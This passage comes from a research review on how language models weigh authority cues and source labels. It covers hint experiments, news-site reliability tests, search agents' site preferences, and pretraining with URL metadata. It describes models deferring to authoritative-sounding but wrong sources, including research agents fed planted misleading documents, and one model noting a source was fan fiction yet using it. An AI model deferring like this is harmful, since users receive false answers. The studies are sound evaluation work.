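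To separate these effects, researchers need to vary a claim's truth independently of its apparent backing. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) does this with a benchmark that pairs true and false claims with real and fake citations in every combination. A model is judging content if it believes true claims that lack a genuine citation and rejects false claims that have one, but not if it believes any claim with a citation.

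### How far a professor, a friend or a dog moves the answer

Counting how often a model switches its answer misses changes too small to cause a switch. Guo and colleagues measured how much a hint changes the probability of each option. They gave three small models (Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3-3B) four-option questions with a hint that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thought a particular option was correct. The models could reason before answering. The researchers ran each prompt 200 or 500 times to estimate the probabilities with and without the hint.

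A simple formula, called an exponential tilt, described the results well. The hint multiplies the probability of the option it names by a factor e^Δ, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If p is the probability of the hinted option beforehand, its new probability is

p · e^Δ / (1 + p(e^Δ − 1))

The other options shrink in proportion, so their ratios to one another stay the same. Δ is the log-odds shift, and it has two parts:

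Δ = α(source) + η(question, option)

The first part depends only on the source. The second measures how easily a hint from any source can push the model towards that option on that question.

On average, a dog's hint raised the log-odds of the answer it picked by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, while a professor's hint raised them by 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. A friend's hint had about the same effect as a dog's. Suppose Qwen initially gives an answer a 20% probability. The average shift would raise that to 73% if a dog picked the answer and to 92% if a professor did.

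The average shift was nearly constant for options that started anywhere between 10% and 90%, as it would be for a reader who follows Bayes' rule. The problem is the size of the shift, which was 2.40 for the dog. On a four-option question, a shift that large is appropriate for a source that is right 79% of the time. Qwen was in effect treating the dog as that reliable, and the professor as right 94% of the time.

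The second part of Δ is also hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Hints had much larger effects on some questions than on others, and questions where the dog's hint had a large effect were usually ones where the friend's did too (correlations between 0.78 and 0.89). When the researchers predicted the effect of one source's hint from the effects of the other two sources' hints on the same question, their error was a quarter to a third of what it was when they ignored differences between questions. Much of a hint's effect therefore depended on the question and the option rather than on who gave the hint.

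Guo and colleagues stated the source's accuracy in the prompt so they could compare the models with an exact standard. They described a predictor that was right a given percentage of the time and otherwise was equally likely to pick any of the wrong options.

| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rules the option out | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
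| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

A predictor with 25% accuracy is no better than guessing, yet its hint raised the average probability of the option it named from 49% to 85% in Qwen and to 72% in Gemma. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when it was *never* right. But Gemma trusted an accurate source too little, moving less than half as far as it should have for one that was right 95% of the time.

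This is stronger evidence of a mistake than the switches in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, because the prompt told the models exactly how reliable the source was. The models did respond to negative information when it was put more plainly. When a professor thought a given option was *not* the answer, the log-odds of that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models still moved slightly, by about 0.44, towards an answer from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". When the hint appeared in a document from an outside website, a warning not to rely on it reduced the shift by 1 to 2, but the shift remained clearly positive.

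Larger models may make better use of a source's stated accuracy. It barely affected the small Gemma model, but in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, Gemma-4-31B, from the same family, followed a source described as 90% accurate far more often than one described as 20% accurate. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-32B did not distinguish between the two.

### Rewarding good and useless sources equally

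Reward training could produce this kind of indiscriminate response. Suppose training gives a model a reward R whenever it picks the hinted option and penalises it, with weight β, for moving away from its original behaviour. The best strategy then adds R/β to the log-odds of the hinted option. This increase is the same for every source because the reward does not depend on who gave the hint.

That formula compares a model before and after training on the same hinted question. The experiments with professors and dogs compare a trained model's answers with and without a hint. Guo and colleagues connect the two:

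final shift = A + B − C

A is the shift the hint caused before training. B is the change training makes to the hinted option's log-odds when the hint is present, and C is the change it makes to them when the hint is absent.

They tested this on a very small model and 800 artificial questions, each with four possible answers. In the first phase, the model learned to respond correctly to two sources. One was right about 47.5% of the time, so the correct shift was 1. The other was no better than guessing, so the correct shift was 0. In the second phase, the model received the same reward for choosing the hinted option whichever source gave the hint, and whether or not the option was right.

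With the experiment's values (R = 1 and β = 0.6), B would be 1.67 for both sources if training reached the best strategy. If answers without hints stayed the same, the useless source would end up with a shift of 1.67 and the informative one with 2.67. The model would then treat the useless source, which only guesses, as if it were right 64% of the time. In the experiment, the useless source did gain a substantial positive shift, and the informative one kept its lead. The released models show a similar pattern. A professor shifts their answers more than a dog does, but a dog still shifts them a lot.

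Training also changed the model's answers to questions without hints, even though the second phase contained no such questions. In this version of the experiment, that change explains much of why both sources could easily shift the model's answers to the same questions. The final shifts for the two sources had a correlation of about 0.8, which fell to 0.32 after the researchers removed the effect of C.

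The experiment shows that this mechanism can work, but not that it produced the behaviour of Qwen or Gemma. Guo and colleagues chose which stage of training to analyse because its results looked like those of the released models, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. The problem in the artificial task clearly arose because the model was rewarded for agreeing with a source, which gave it no incentive to keep ignoring the useless one. Rewarding correct answers would provide that incentive, as long as the training data included sources of different quality.

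### Human and AI labels

Developers often train models on human preferences, and people have biases about sources too. For *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 150 health questions from human professionals and from GPT-4o, then labelled each answer as written by a human or generated by AI, sometimes falsely. Forty people without medical backgrounds each rated their trust in 12 answers on a five-point scale.

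| Actual author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted an answer slightly more when the label credited a human, yet they rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the human-written ones. Accurate labels would therefore have narrowed the gap by lowering trust in GPT-4o's answers, which readers otherwise preferred. An AI label may still have a benefit, since eye-tracking showed that people looked at the text more often when they saw one. However, trust is not the same as accuracy, and the study did not test whether closer reading led to better judgements.

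Eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also rated answers with the human label higher, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Sun and colleagues warn that training on human preferences may teach models to rely on labels as people do. The similarity between the models' ratings and people's is consistent with that explanation, but the models could also have learned to rely on labels from ordinary text in pretraining. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help distinguish between these explanations.

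Whether a source is called an expert affects a model's answers more than whether it is called human. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* tested four models on yes/no questions after telling them that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. When nine experts were wrong, the models gave the experts' answer 36.5% of the time on reading-comprehension questions and 63.9% of the time on moral ones. For nine other language models, the figures were 16.0% and 38.7%. Nine friends had about the same influence as nine language models.

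In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. The tested models rarely changed their answers. When they did, they moved towards the human 81% to 95% of the time if the human was an expert, but only 28% to 40% of the time if the human was a friend, so a language model's opinion counted for more than a friend's.

The advice in the first experiment was right half the time, which makes it worthless on a yes/no question. But the models saw each prompt separately, so they couldn't learn this, and giving experts extra weight was a reasonable guess. The extra weight was also not extreme. On the reading-comprehension questions, nine wrong experts moved the log-odds of Llama 3.3 70B's answer by about 8 on average. If Llama treated the nine as independent, a shift of that size is the right response to experts who are each correct 71% of the time. The experiment shows that models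 rank sources by their titles, but not that they trust experts too much.

### Where the effect appears inside a model

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested finer differences in rank by giving 11 models questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a line saying that someone at one of four levels of expertise favored a particular option. Without this line, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly. An endorsement of a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when it came from a first-year medical student, 3.3 from a third-year student, 9.3 from a chief resident and 35.6 from a board-certified physician. The model also became more certain of its answers after the physician's endorsement.

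Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason are just as susceptible as others. Their method gives this limited support, because they read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write out any reasoning. On the mathematics questions, most models scored not far above chance even without an endorsement. Guo and colleagues' results are better evidence, since their models did reason first. Guo and colleagues also note a conflicting result from Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that describing a source as an expert made little difference.

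In a follow-up, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) looked for the point at which authority overrides the right answer. They gave three models medical questions with wrong hints from people of different rank, and examined what the models' internal activity indicated about the answer at each of the layers that process text in sequence. In these models, the signal for the correct answer was present in earlier layers but was lost at a critical layer late in the sequence, so at least some of the errors were not simply due to missing knowledge. The loss was greater for higher-ranking sources, and letting the model reason in writing only partly reversed it.

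Mammen and colleagues tried to remove the effect by changing a model's internal activity. They collected correct answers in different styles, such as a professor's technical prose and a schoolchild's casual explanation, without any label saying who wrote them. They then averaged the activity that each style produced and took the difference:

v = average for expert-style answers − average for novice-style answers

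When the researchers subtracted v from a model's activity as it answered, a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer reduced accuracy less. Adding v made the model more receptive to sources of low standing. Changing the activity seemed to work best in the middle layers, although the researchers did not test the layers systematically.

They infer that models represent a job title and an expert's way of writing similarly. That would explain why subtracting v, a direction built from style alone, also weakens the effect of a title. But their two styles differ in formality and precision as well as in apparent expertise, so v could represent any of these. A developer would also need to know whether subtracting v removes the benefit of listening to experts who are right.

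Removing names and titles from a prompt may not remove every sign of authority. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, separated stated credentials from formal, expert-sounding language and found that models often confuse such language with truth. An anonymised message in technical prose may therefore keep some of the influence of the deleted title. To remove that influence, the developer would have to rewrite every message in the same plain style, at the risk of losing details that the model needs to judge the claim.

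## Does the trust models give a named source match its reliability?

When a source is a named newspaper, a model can use everything it has read about that newspaper, which it can't do with a title such as "expert" that could belong to anyone. Naming sources therefore helps only if what the model has learned about them is accurate and it uses that knowledge when it answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that changed prompts, and the one training experiment concerns online shops.

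### Claims from 132 news sites

Ashkinaze and colleagues built a test called Learn2Discern to measure how far models move towards a source's claim. A model first answers a numerical question, such as a trivia question or one about a country's economy in a given year. The researchers multiply the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, tell the model that a news site gave the result as the answer, and ask the question again. They chose 132 real sites, with 22 for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity. The reliability scores combine several existing ratings.

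The update is the distance between the model's two answers. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the site's reliability. A score of 1 would mean that the model always moved further for more reliable sites, and 0 that there was no such tendency. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the improvement on offer:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

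This is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer.

Suppose a model is asked how many countries are in Africa and first answers 50. The correct answer is 54. A claim of 53 would improve on the model's answer by 4 − 1 = 3, and a claim of 40 by 4 − 14 = −10. If the model moves to 52 after the first claim and to 45 after the second, its updates are 2 and 5. It moved further for the worse claim, which lowers its truth discernment. Its source discernment rises if the claim of 53 moves it by 3 when a reliable site makes the claim and by 1 when an unreliable site does.

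A completely credulous model would usually score below zero on truth discernment, because false claims tend to be further from its initial answer than true ones. If it always moved halfway to the claim, its updates here would be 1.5 for the true claim and 5 for the false one.

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. Overall, the models' updates had a correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The table shows results for six of the models, including how often each kept a correct answer when a site contradicted it.

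| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.036 | 0.05 | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.032 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

Newer models had better truth discernment than their predecessors in every pair the researchers compared, and larger models did in every pair except Qwen's. Source discernment showed no such trend, and it fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model detect an implausible number, while judging a news site requires specific knowledge that training may not provide.

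The overall correlation could understate how much models use reliability, because it pools questions about percentages with questions whose answers may run into the billions. Comparing two sites that make the same claim on the same question avoids this problem. Models moved further for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, counting ties as half. But ties must have been common, since models didn't change their answer at all in 48% of trials. If three-quarters of the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that models moved further for the more reliable site in 58% of the remaining pairs, which would still be a weak preference.

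In this experiment, reliable and unreliable sites made the same false claims, so a model that ignored the names lost no accuracy. The standard for judging a model's trust is what would be sensible on the real web, and users seem to share that standard. In a survey, American chatbot users rated their agreement that chatbots should change their beliefs more in response to reliable sources at about 8 out of 9 on average.

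Models might also have ignored the names because only the user had told them what a site said. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that the claim came from the models' own web search. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, never significantly different from zero.

### Rating a source and using the rating

To find out which step fails, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate a site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their new answer, and told them to update more for reliable sites. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the reference scores, so they were only partly accurate. Their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. Source discernment measured against the reference scores rose to 0.089, about three times its value without the instruction but still low.

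The correlation of 0.46 is probably too high, because the models saw the claim before they rated the site, and an absurd number in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the update. If reliability affected updates only through a stable view of each site, the two correlations would imply source discernment of roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, which is twice the observed value. Asking for the rating before showing the claim would separate the two effects.

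Newer models do respond to reliability when the prompt states it as a number. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions in which a source endorsed a wrong option. The models followed the source more often as its stated past accuracy rose. When the prompt gives only a name, the model has to estimate the source's reliability itself, and the Learn2Discern results suggest that much of the information about reliability is lost at that step. However, the newest model in the Learn2Discern test was GPT-5, so the newer models may also be better at judging names.

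Models differ in how readily they defer to a named source. When a source the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, contradicted the model's answer, Sonnet 5 switched to the source's answer 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%. The source was right on half of these questions, so neither policy is obviously better.

### Strong preferences between publishers

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about names. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of news stories, papers or products with the same content but different sources, and asked which was better. The larger models had strong preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on how to rank the sources.

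Some of the models' preferences between sources were sensible. Models chose a paper labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% when it was computer vision. They were less consistent when the researchers replaced names with credentials. A model could value a source described as "K years old" differently from one "established in year Y", even though both descriptions gave the same age.

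Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents left-wing, centrist and right-wing coverage of the same news. With the sources hidden, models tended to pass over the right-wing articles, and showing the sources increased this tendency. When the researchers swapped the labels, models chose right-wing articles much more often if they carried the names of left-wing or centrist sources. Telling models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the skew worse.

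The contrast probably comes from the studies' designs, since both tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. Khan and colleagues made the model choose between two items that differed only in their source, so even a slight preference could settle the choice. They also asked about quality, such as which story had higher journalistic standards, which invites the model to judge the publisher. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for a number, so the model's own answer and the plausibility of the claim could affect the response as well as the site's name.

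The studies also measured different things. Khan and colleagues counted any consistent preference, whether or not it was warranted, while Learn2Discern counts only preferences that follow reliability. A model that strongly favoured famous but unreliable sites would show strong preferences in the first study but score poorly in the second. Such a bias would fit the larger correlation with popularity, which Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect models have learned to use as a shortcut for trustworthiness. But at 0.07, that correlation is too small to account for strong preferences.

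How often a name appears in training text doesn't explain the rankings either, at least on the measure Khan and colleagues tried. They counted how often outlets appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large text collections. Fox News had a high count and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings.

### The same source, alone and contradicted

*The SMeL Test* helps explain the contrast, because it puts the same unreliable sources in different situations. Its documents describe invented agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitates the style of a site such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or fanfiction.net and has a matching web address. In one task, the answer appears only in an unreliable document, and the prompt tells the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and say "I don't know" if necessary. In another, a reliable document contradicts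 the unreliable one. In a third, the model writes a summary from two documents that contain different facts. The table shows error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was *Britannica*.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradicted by *Britannica* | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
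| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always repeated a figure from fan fiction when it had no other source, but it nearly always chose *Britannica* when the two conflicted. When they covered different facts, o3 included material from the fan fiction in about half of its summaries. Models therefore seem to use what they know about sources mainly to choose between conflicting documents. In Learn2Discern, no second site contradicts the first, which may be another reason reliability made so little difference there.

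The documents also differ in style, so we can't attribute the correct choices to the web address alone. Schuster and colleagues control for this by using equally plausible conflicting facts, but they compare types of source, such as newspapers and social media, rather than individual publishers.

Larger models were not reliably better on the SMeL tasks, but models that reason before answering did better when documents conflicted. Even so, a reasoning model can identify an unreliable source and then use it anyway. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a document was fan fiction and needed caution. It then drafted a sentence alluding to a grant programme found only in that document, and the final summary named the programme.

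### News brands on a screenshot

Models can seem well informed about an outlet's reliability when asked about the outlet itself. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on screenshots of news articles. They changed only the name at the top of the page and asked whether the outlet was a credible, trustworthy news source. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" ranged from +6.32 for *The New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. The ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets.

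This correlation is much higher than the 0.41 for models' ratings in Learn2Discern, but the task was easier because the researchers chose four respected outlets and four tabloids, all famous. If the reference ranking put all four respected outlets first, a model that could only tell the two groups apart, and ordered the outlets within each group at random, would average a correlation of about 0.76. The observed correlation has a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 1.00. The clearest mistake was scoring the *Daily Mail* (+1.48) above the *Daily Mirror* (+1.06), although Media Bias/Fact Check ranks the *Mirror* higher.

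Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's name influenced the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. A respected outlet with poor sourcing still scored +1.58, while a tabloid with good sourcing scored −1.00.

This looks worse than it is because the question asks about the *source*, so relying mostly on the name is reasonable. The effect persisted across five versions of the credibility question, though its size varied. The model could also detect the sourcing, since its answers followed the content when the researchers asked whether the article cited specific sources. In the full comparison of seven models, the outlet's name outweighed the content in five, while the author's name did so in none.

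### Agents that run their own searches

All these experiments give the model its sources. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) instead let 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

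Every model preferred some sites and avoided others. When a result from an avoided site met one more requirement than a result from a preferred site, and the model chose only one of them, it typically chose the worse result 68% of the time. It chose the worse result 2% of the time when the preferred site had the better one, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

Those figures exaggerate the influence of names. The researchers used the same searches to work out which sites were preferred, and a site's results may have had advantages that the list of requirements missed. Hiding site names and web addresses gives a better measure, and doing so reduced the average preference for favoured sites by 5.8 points and the average aversion to avoided ones by 5.9. The typical figures for the most common sites were 15 points in favour and 18 against, so much of the original preference probably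 came from the results themselves.

Names had a larger effect when the researchers showed just two results that met the same requirements and swapped their sources. Attaching a preferred site's name to a result made GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to choose it, by 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers. Newer models can therefore also have strong preferences between names.

A shop's name can be useful evidence when a result omits information such as the price. Some models gave a shop's usually low prices as their reason for choosing it. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, the preferred shop lost 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose it about 94% of the time, so the missing price explained only a little of that model's preference.

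Telling models that the web address had no relation to the price changed almost nothing, but telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. Khan and colleagues' instruction not to favour any source also failed. In Liao and Cao's test, however, an instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the name's excess influence by 89%. Prompts may work better when they give the model something to use in place of the name, though the tasks and models differ too much between tests to be sure.

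Research agents, which run many searches and then write a report, can also give too much weight to an impressive name. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted documents supporting false conclusions into the search results of two open-source agents, each run with three different models. The reports adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the documents came from high-authority institutions and 46.2% when they came from low-authority ones. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, the rates were 54% and 8%. A language model had generated the institutions, so they had no record of reliability, and the agents were responding to how authoritative they appeared. Format mattered more than institution in the open-source agents, where documents written like academic papers succeeded 61.0% of the time and social media posts 37.5%.

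The three models that ran these agents had also helped screen the documents. Each model had classified every document in the final set as misleading when its only task was to check the documents with a search engine. But the models often accepted the documents' conclusions when they ran the agents.

### Teaching a model which names to prefer

Song and colleagues also tested how training could create a preference. They used preference training, in which a model sees two responses to a request and learns to favour the better one. Here, the two responses recommended different products, which the researchers had labelled with the names of invented shops such as Kelto and Varnis. The model was always trained to favour the response with the better product, but in one version that product carried Kelto's name 80% of the time. The models then had to choose between products that met the same requirements.

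| How often the better product carried the target shop's name in training | How often models then chose that shop between equal products |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25–29% |
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |

The same method changed preferences for real shops. Before training, three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time.

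Song and colleagues describe the learned preference as a shortcut. It also reflects a fairly accurate reputation, because Kelto had the better product four times out of five in training. Relying on that reputation would be useful to a buyer who couldn't inspect the goods, but it becomes a bias when the product descriptions already contain everything the buyer needs.

The experiment suggests a way to match models' trust in news sites to the sites' reliability, although nobody ran it on news. If the accurate answers in preference training came more often from reliable outlets, a model could learn which outlets deserve more weight. But if raters favoured outlets they had heard of, the model would learn to trust well-known outlets instead.

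### Weighting sources before the model sees them

A developer who doesn't trust the model to weigh sources can have the search system do it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each type of source a reliability weight and multiplied it by the document's similarity to the question:

score = similarity × reliability weight

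Each document's score is its similarity multiplied by its weight. A document with a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below one with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.9, which scores 0.54. In a test with 120 health documents, the share of the top five results counted as correct rose from 48% to 72%.

The test was small, and it assumed that the documents' labels correctly identified the poor sources. On the open web, somebody has to rate sites and choose a weight for those without a rating. A developer can avoid this by searching only a chosen collection, but *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that such a collection can't cover every question. Users with unusual questions would get no answer, or one based only on the model's training.

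## Does training with source labels weaken judgement when labels are missing?

A developer who puts source labels on training documents usually can't count on having them when people use the model. Users paste in paragraphs without saying where they came from, or ask questions with no document. The model then has to work out from the text what kind of source it is reading. If every training document had a label, the model may never have had to learn how to do this. Developers of large models do use such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes starting each pretraining example with a line that gives its content type, language, domain and source.

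The experiments on this risk use labels that mark where a text comes from or how it was written, not whether it is true. Researchers then measure how well the models complete texts, answer exam questions or recognise a style. Any lesson about trust is therefore an inference, based on the idea that a model has one less reason to doubt a passage if it can't tell that the passage reads like fan fiction.

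### Artificial languages with labelled rules

Higuchi and colleagues, in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial languages so they would know exactly what each label revealed. Each text starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three new symbols, further rules replace each of those, and the string after five rounds is the text. Each round uses one of two rule sets, picked at random for each text, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Like the source of a web page, the grammar shapes the whole text, but the reader doesn't see it directly.

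Five slots before each text could show which rule set was used in each round. The researchers trained small models with labels for none, one, three or all five of the rounds. In a random half of the texts, all the slots held masks (placeholder tokens that carry no information), so every model had some practice with unlabelled texts.

In the main test, a model received the beginning of an unlabelled text and wrote the rest. A completion counted as correct if the combined rules of all the grammars could have produced the whole text.

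| Rounds labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With five-token prompts, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. With 25-token prompts, they had caught up, and the models trained with one or three labels were about 6 points ahead of the model trained without labels.

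Higuchi and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise which grammar a text came from. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the grammar's rule sets from a model's internal activity. For the models trained with three or five labels, the probes did no better than chance after five tokens. Most of the gap between these models and the unlabelled one had disappeared after 50 or 100 tokens, so the labelled models could recognise a grammar but needed more text.

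### How a label can replace inference

When the label is missing, a model in effect has to average over the labels the text might have had. Write x for the prompt, y for the continuation and s for the label. The model's predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to each continuation, is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, s) · p(s | x)

where the sum runs over all possible labels. The term p(s | x) is the model's guess about the label, based on the prompt. The term p(y | x, s) is its prediction for a text with that label.

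When a training text is labelled with its source s, the model practises only p(y | x, s), predicting the continuation y from the preceding text x and the source, because it can read s instead of guessing it. Higuchi and colleagues argue that such a model becomes good at continuing a text from a known grammar but bad at identifying the grammar. A long prompt makes the grammar obvious, so the model can continue the text well despite being bad at identifying grammars.

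Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a medical journal or a health forum, and that its opening phrase is nine times as common in the journal. The next word is "significant" with probability 80% in the journal and 10% in the forum. A model that uses the phrase to infer the source gives the journal a probability of 90%, so it gives "significant" a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. A model that has learned both styles equally well but doesn't use the phrase gives "significant" a probability of 45%. After several paragraphs, both models would assign nearly all the probability to the correct source and would make the same prediction.

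The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels. The comparison model trained entirely on masked texts, but only half of the labelled models' texts were masked, so the labelled models had half as much practice at identifying grammars without labels. This may explain some of their failure. Training another unlabelled model on just the masked half would show how much.

The fall from 81% to zero probably also exaggerates the damage, because all the models predicted the next token about equally well on unlabelled texts. At position 5, the average error was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the one trained with five labels. Models with such similar errors should produce similar completions if the software draws each token at random from their predicted probabilities.

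The results for one-token prompts suggest that it didn't. On these prompts, the model with one labelled round scored 20%, with a spread of 40 points. Five training runs would give these figures if one run got every completion right and the other four got none right. That would happen if the software always picked the most likely next token, so that the same prompt always led to the same completion. A few completions could then decide the score for a very short prompt. The probes also show a loss, and they don't depend on how the software picks tokens. However, a model may use information that a simple probe can't find.

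### Web addresses before real documents

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues introduce MeCo, a method that trains a model on text labelled with its web domain, then drops the labels for the last 10% of training. They also tested keeping the labels throughout. They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. The test prompts contained five solved examples and no web addresses.

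| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses on every document throughout | 50.3 |
| Addresses on 90% of documents, mixed with 10% without | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90% of training, then none (MeCo) | 56.7 |

A model that had always seen an address in training lost more than 5 points when the address was missing. On one set of difficult science questions, its score fell from 42.7 to 28.8. Leaving the addresses off a tenth of the training text was enough to turn the loss into a gain. The model may therefore have done badly because a document without an address was an unfamiliar format, which could lower its score even if it was perfectly able to recognise sources.

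MeCo matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens while using a third fewer tokens. Its gain over standard training was 0.2 points at 600 million parameters, 1.0 at 1.6 billion, and 0.6 at both 3 billion and 8 billion. Gao and colleagues trained each model once. They estimate that chance moves the average by about 0.1 points, but the runs behind that estimate shared the first 90% of their training, so the true variation is probably larger.

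For *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They put the full web address before 90% of the documents and left the other 10% unlabelled throughout training. With five solved examples in the prompt, the model averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for a model trained the standard way, and it needed 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's final score. Without solved examples, it averaged 46.9, compared with 46.7 for the standard model.

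Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi take this as confirmation of the result from artificial languages. It supports the benefit found there, since the addresses helped only when the prompt was long, but not the harm, since the model did no worse than the standard one on shorter prompts. However, even a benchmark question without examples usually has more than five tokens, so these tests don't cover the prompt lengths at which the artificial-language models failed. Adding solved examples also shows the model what kind of answer to give, as well as lengthening the prompt.

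The size of the benefit is uncertain too. When Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tried the MeCo recipe itself, the model scored 46.7 with examples and 46.2 without, no better than standard training. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain this.

### Recognising a source without its address

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with real web addresses by leaving the address slot empty. They recorded each model's internal activity after it had read up to 100 tokens of a document, then used probes to identify from that activity which of 13 writers had written a *Guardian* article, or how educational a web page was. The probes did better on both tasks with models trained with addresses than with the standard model.

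This result is compatible with the one from the artificial languages, although they look like opposites. Labels made the grammar harder to detect in the artificial languages, but most of that gap had also disappeared by 100 tokens. Probing the same models after the first five or ten words of an article would better test whether addresses delay recognition.

The same researchers found that much of the benefit of an address may have little to do with the source. Full addresses gave an average of 47.7, compared with 46.7 for standard training. The domain alone gave 47.2 and the rest of the address gave 46.9. The rest of the address often works as a short summary of the page, so it gives the model a preview of the content. Putting the same five new tokens before every document gave 47.1, almost as much as the domain, although these tokens carried no information about the source.

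A developer could also put the label after the document. The model then has to predict the source from the text, a skill it might not learn when the label comes first. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that full addresses at the end barely changed the benchmark average (46.8) but still improved the model's grasp of writing style and quality. The end may therefore be the better place for a label if the developer cares more about judging unlabelled text than about benchmark scores. Nobody has tested whether labels there make a model more sceptical of text that resembles a poor source.

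### Supplying an address later

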